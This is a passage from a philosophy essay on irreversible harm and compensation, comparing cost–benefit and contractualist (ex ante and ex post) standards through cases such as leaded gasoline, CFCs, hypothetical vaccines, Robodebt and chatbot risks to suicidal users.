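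Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) adopts his definition. The definition avoids the UN test's problem with childhood injuries. But nobody can say what sum would be enough, because nobody knows how an injured child's life would otherwise have gone.

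Courts usually hear a case before ordering the loser to pay. But if the harm is irreparable, meaning that money could not repair it, they may order the defendant to stop before the trial. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) argues that courts should also consider whether a mistaken order would give one side a benefit that nobody could later take back. Suppose a company keeps selling a dangerous product during a three-year trial and then loses. The injured customers cannot regain their health, and the company may keep the market position it gained.

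Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes three ways a loss can be irreparable: nothing can restore the earlier position, the available remedies are not enough, or outsiders can never know whether they are enough. The third fits lead well. A pupil exposed to lead may do better after extra teaching, but her teachers will not know whether she has made up the whole loss.

### Is every loss irreversible?

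Calling a harm irreversible does not by itself show that anyone should prevent it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. If a company delays drilling for oil by five years, the world permanently loses the use of the oil during those years.

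Every death is irreversible, whether it results from pollution or from a regulator's delay in approving a medicine. A decision often involves irreversible losses either way, so pointing out that a loss is irreversible isn't enough to decide what to do.

Sunstein identifies two more useful senses. The first comes from economics and concerns option value, the value of keeping a choice open while people learn more. Suppose a company can release a product now or test it for a year, and there is a 10 percent chance that the product is harmful. If it is, a year of use would do $20 billion of damage before anyone noticed, so releasing it now has an expected cost of

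0.10 × $20 billion = $2 billion.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing harm, and delaying its release for a year of testing would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. If the company could fully repair the harm for $5 billion, the expected cost of repair would be $0.5 billion, and it should release the product. If the harm were permanent and its expected cost were more than $1 billion, the company should wait. Irreversibility therefore makes it worth paying more for caution. This assumes that a year of testing would reveal the harm, but it would not have revealed the effect of childhood lead exposure on people's IQ at 38.

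Sunstein's other sense comes from environmental ethics. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from anything that could replace them. They are not infinitely bad, but more of something else does not make up for them. Sunstein acknowledges that this sense does not imply any particular policy. But it is a reason to doubt that a cheque for $89,075 would fully compensate the child beside the road, even if it covered all the earnings she lost.

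### Some permanent harm is unavoidable

A rule against all permanent harm would forbid most useful technologies, and people would die as a result. Endörfer gives the example of ambulances, which may break ordinary traffic rules in an emergency. Suppose that by speeding they kill one pedestrian but save two patients who would otherwise die. Vaccines present the same choice if they save many children but very rarely kill one.

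This argument refutes the view that nobody may ever be permanently harmed for others' benefit. But it is strongest when the losses on both sides are comparable. Endörfer notes, for example, that an ambulance should not run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold.

The harm must also be necessary to the benefit. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer discusses, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. Cars can run on unleaded gasoline, so people could have had cars without being exposed to lead from their fuel.

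Governments cannot avoid trade-offs between people. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin argues that total welfare is a good guide for public officials, though a poor one for private life. His argument is persuasive when an official is choosing how many ambulances to buy, but less helpful for deciding what the official owes the family of a pedestrian harmed as a result.

### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards?

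The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers an alternative to adding up gains and losses. Under his theory, contractualism, an action is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection decides the matter. Under this theory, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any of theirs.

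*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a dilemma that risk creates for this theory. If people can object to what actually happens to them, most public policies become hard to justify, because somebody usually gets hurt. If they can object only to their prospects, it is unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

Johann Frick defends judging by prospects, known as the ex ante view, with a case that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one:

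- The disabling vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die, but nobody can predict which ones.
- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name.

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. With the risky vaccine, each child can expect 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, more than the 8 for life with a paralysed leg. Any parent who cared only about their own child would therefore choose it. With the selective vaccine, the 1,000 named children can each expect 0.

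| Standard | Disabling or risky vaccine? | Disabling or selective vaccine? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Risky (9.99 million against 8 million) | Selective (9.99 million against 8 million) |
| Kaldor–Hicks, judged beforehand | Risky, because every child's prospects improve | Disabling, if no payment could make up for certain death |
| Strongest objection, judged beforehand | Risky, because every child's prospects improve | Disabling, because each named child would lose 8 and each of the others would gain only 2 |
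| Strongest objection, judged afterwards | Disabling, because each child who dies loses 8 | Disabling, for the same reason |

Most people would probably choose the risky vaccine over the disabling one but hesitate to sacrifice 1,000 named children. Frick's view fits both reactions. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Scanlon originally judged principles by their outcomes (the ex post view), but by 2013 he too favoured judging them by people's prospects.

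Scanlon's earlier objection is still serious. Suppose a government picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. If the research helps everyone enough, the policy could improve each person's prospects before anyone is picked, yet it would still be wrong.

Endörfer also raises a problem about compensation. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million chance of losing an arm to falling debris. An airline could pay $500,000 to each person it injures, or 50 cents to everyone in advance. Both offers are worth 50 cents per person in expectation, so an advance payment of $1 would be the better offer. By that measure, someone who took the $1 and then lost an arm would be owed nothing more, which Endörfer rightly calls callous.

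The alternative is to judge by the worst loss anyone ends up suffering, but then even a tiny risk becomes unacceptable once enough people share it, because somebody is almost certain to be hurt. Endörfer replies that compensation can make many such activities acceptable. Where it can't, as with deaths, he thinks people should accept more restrictions, perhaps by keeping flight paths away from homes. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that judges by outcomes but also counts living under a risk as a burden. He argues that this avoids the main objection to judging by outcomes, which is that it wrongly rules out choices like the risky vaccine.

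The separateness of persons is a good reason to look at who bears the losses as well as the total, even though Bognar argues in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* against using contractualism at all to decide on measures such as lockdowns.

### Do unidentified victims count for less?

Rüger changes the vaccine case slightly to test Frick's view. Doctors have identified the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine cannot help, but a computer failure has destroyed the list. Every child's chance of survival now looks like 99.9 percent, so Frick's view allows the vaccine, even though the same 1,000 children will die.

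Another of Rüger's cases involves 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either kill the one behind ordinary glass or permanently disfigure the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, and everybody can see that a woman called Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are

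- 25/26 × 10 = 9.62 if the villain shoots the one, and
- (10 + 25 × 9.5) / 26 = 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

If we judge by prospects, we would now let Zeta die, although only what people know has changed. This is a strong objection, because a moral theory should not make a death easier to justify just because nobody knows whose it will be.

Frick argues that a person facing certain death has a stronger claim to help than a person facing a small risk of death. Suppose a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that his view then goes too far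 and must be supplemented by other principles.

Public health officials face the same choice, which *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. The EPA faces it when deciding whether to clean the worst gardens first or to reduce exposure a little in many more. Francis starts from the view that many somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious one, but that no number of trivial harms can. Francis argues that protecting many people from a small risk of serious harm should sometimes come before saving a few from the certainty of the same harm.

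In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) defends a narrower distinction. Suppose you must either fire at a person with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing someone is the same, but Zameska argues for destroying the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists, while there may be nobody in the box to whom you owe a justification. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to discount the victims of ozone loss, because they almost certainly exist even though nobody can name them.

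### Lead, ozone loss and AI by both standards

The use of leaded gasoline was unjustified whether we judge it by the risks people faced beforehand or by the harm that followed. Almost every American child born around 1970 had enough lead in their blood to expect some loss of IQ, so one could have predicted that the girl beside the busy road would probably be harmed. Drivers had a much weaker objection to switching to unleaded fuel, which would have cost them a little more.

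The two standards can lead to different conclusions about CFCs. EPA's projections imply that the average American has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying because of ozone loss. That risk is a weak objection to CFCs if the alternative is doing without refrigeration, but a person who dies of melanoma has a very strong objection. But once manufacturers had safer substitutes, there was little reason to take even the small risk.

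Robodebt resembles lead pollution because the people it wrongly accused got nothing in return for the risk. Chatbots are closer to the risky vaccine, since the same person can get both the benefit and the risk, and a sufficiently safe chatbot could improve every user's prospects. But users do not all face the same risk. Frick accepts ignorance of who will be harmed as a justification only when finding out would be too burdensome. OpenAI can already estimate how many users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so it cannot justify the risk to those users by citing the average user's prospects.
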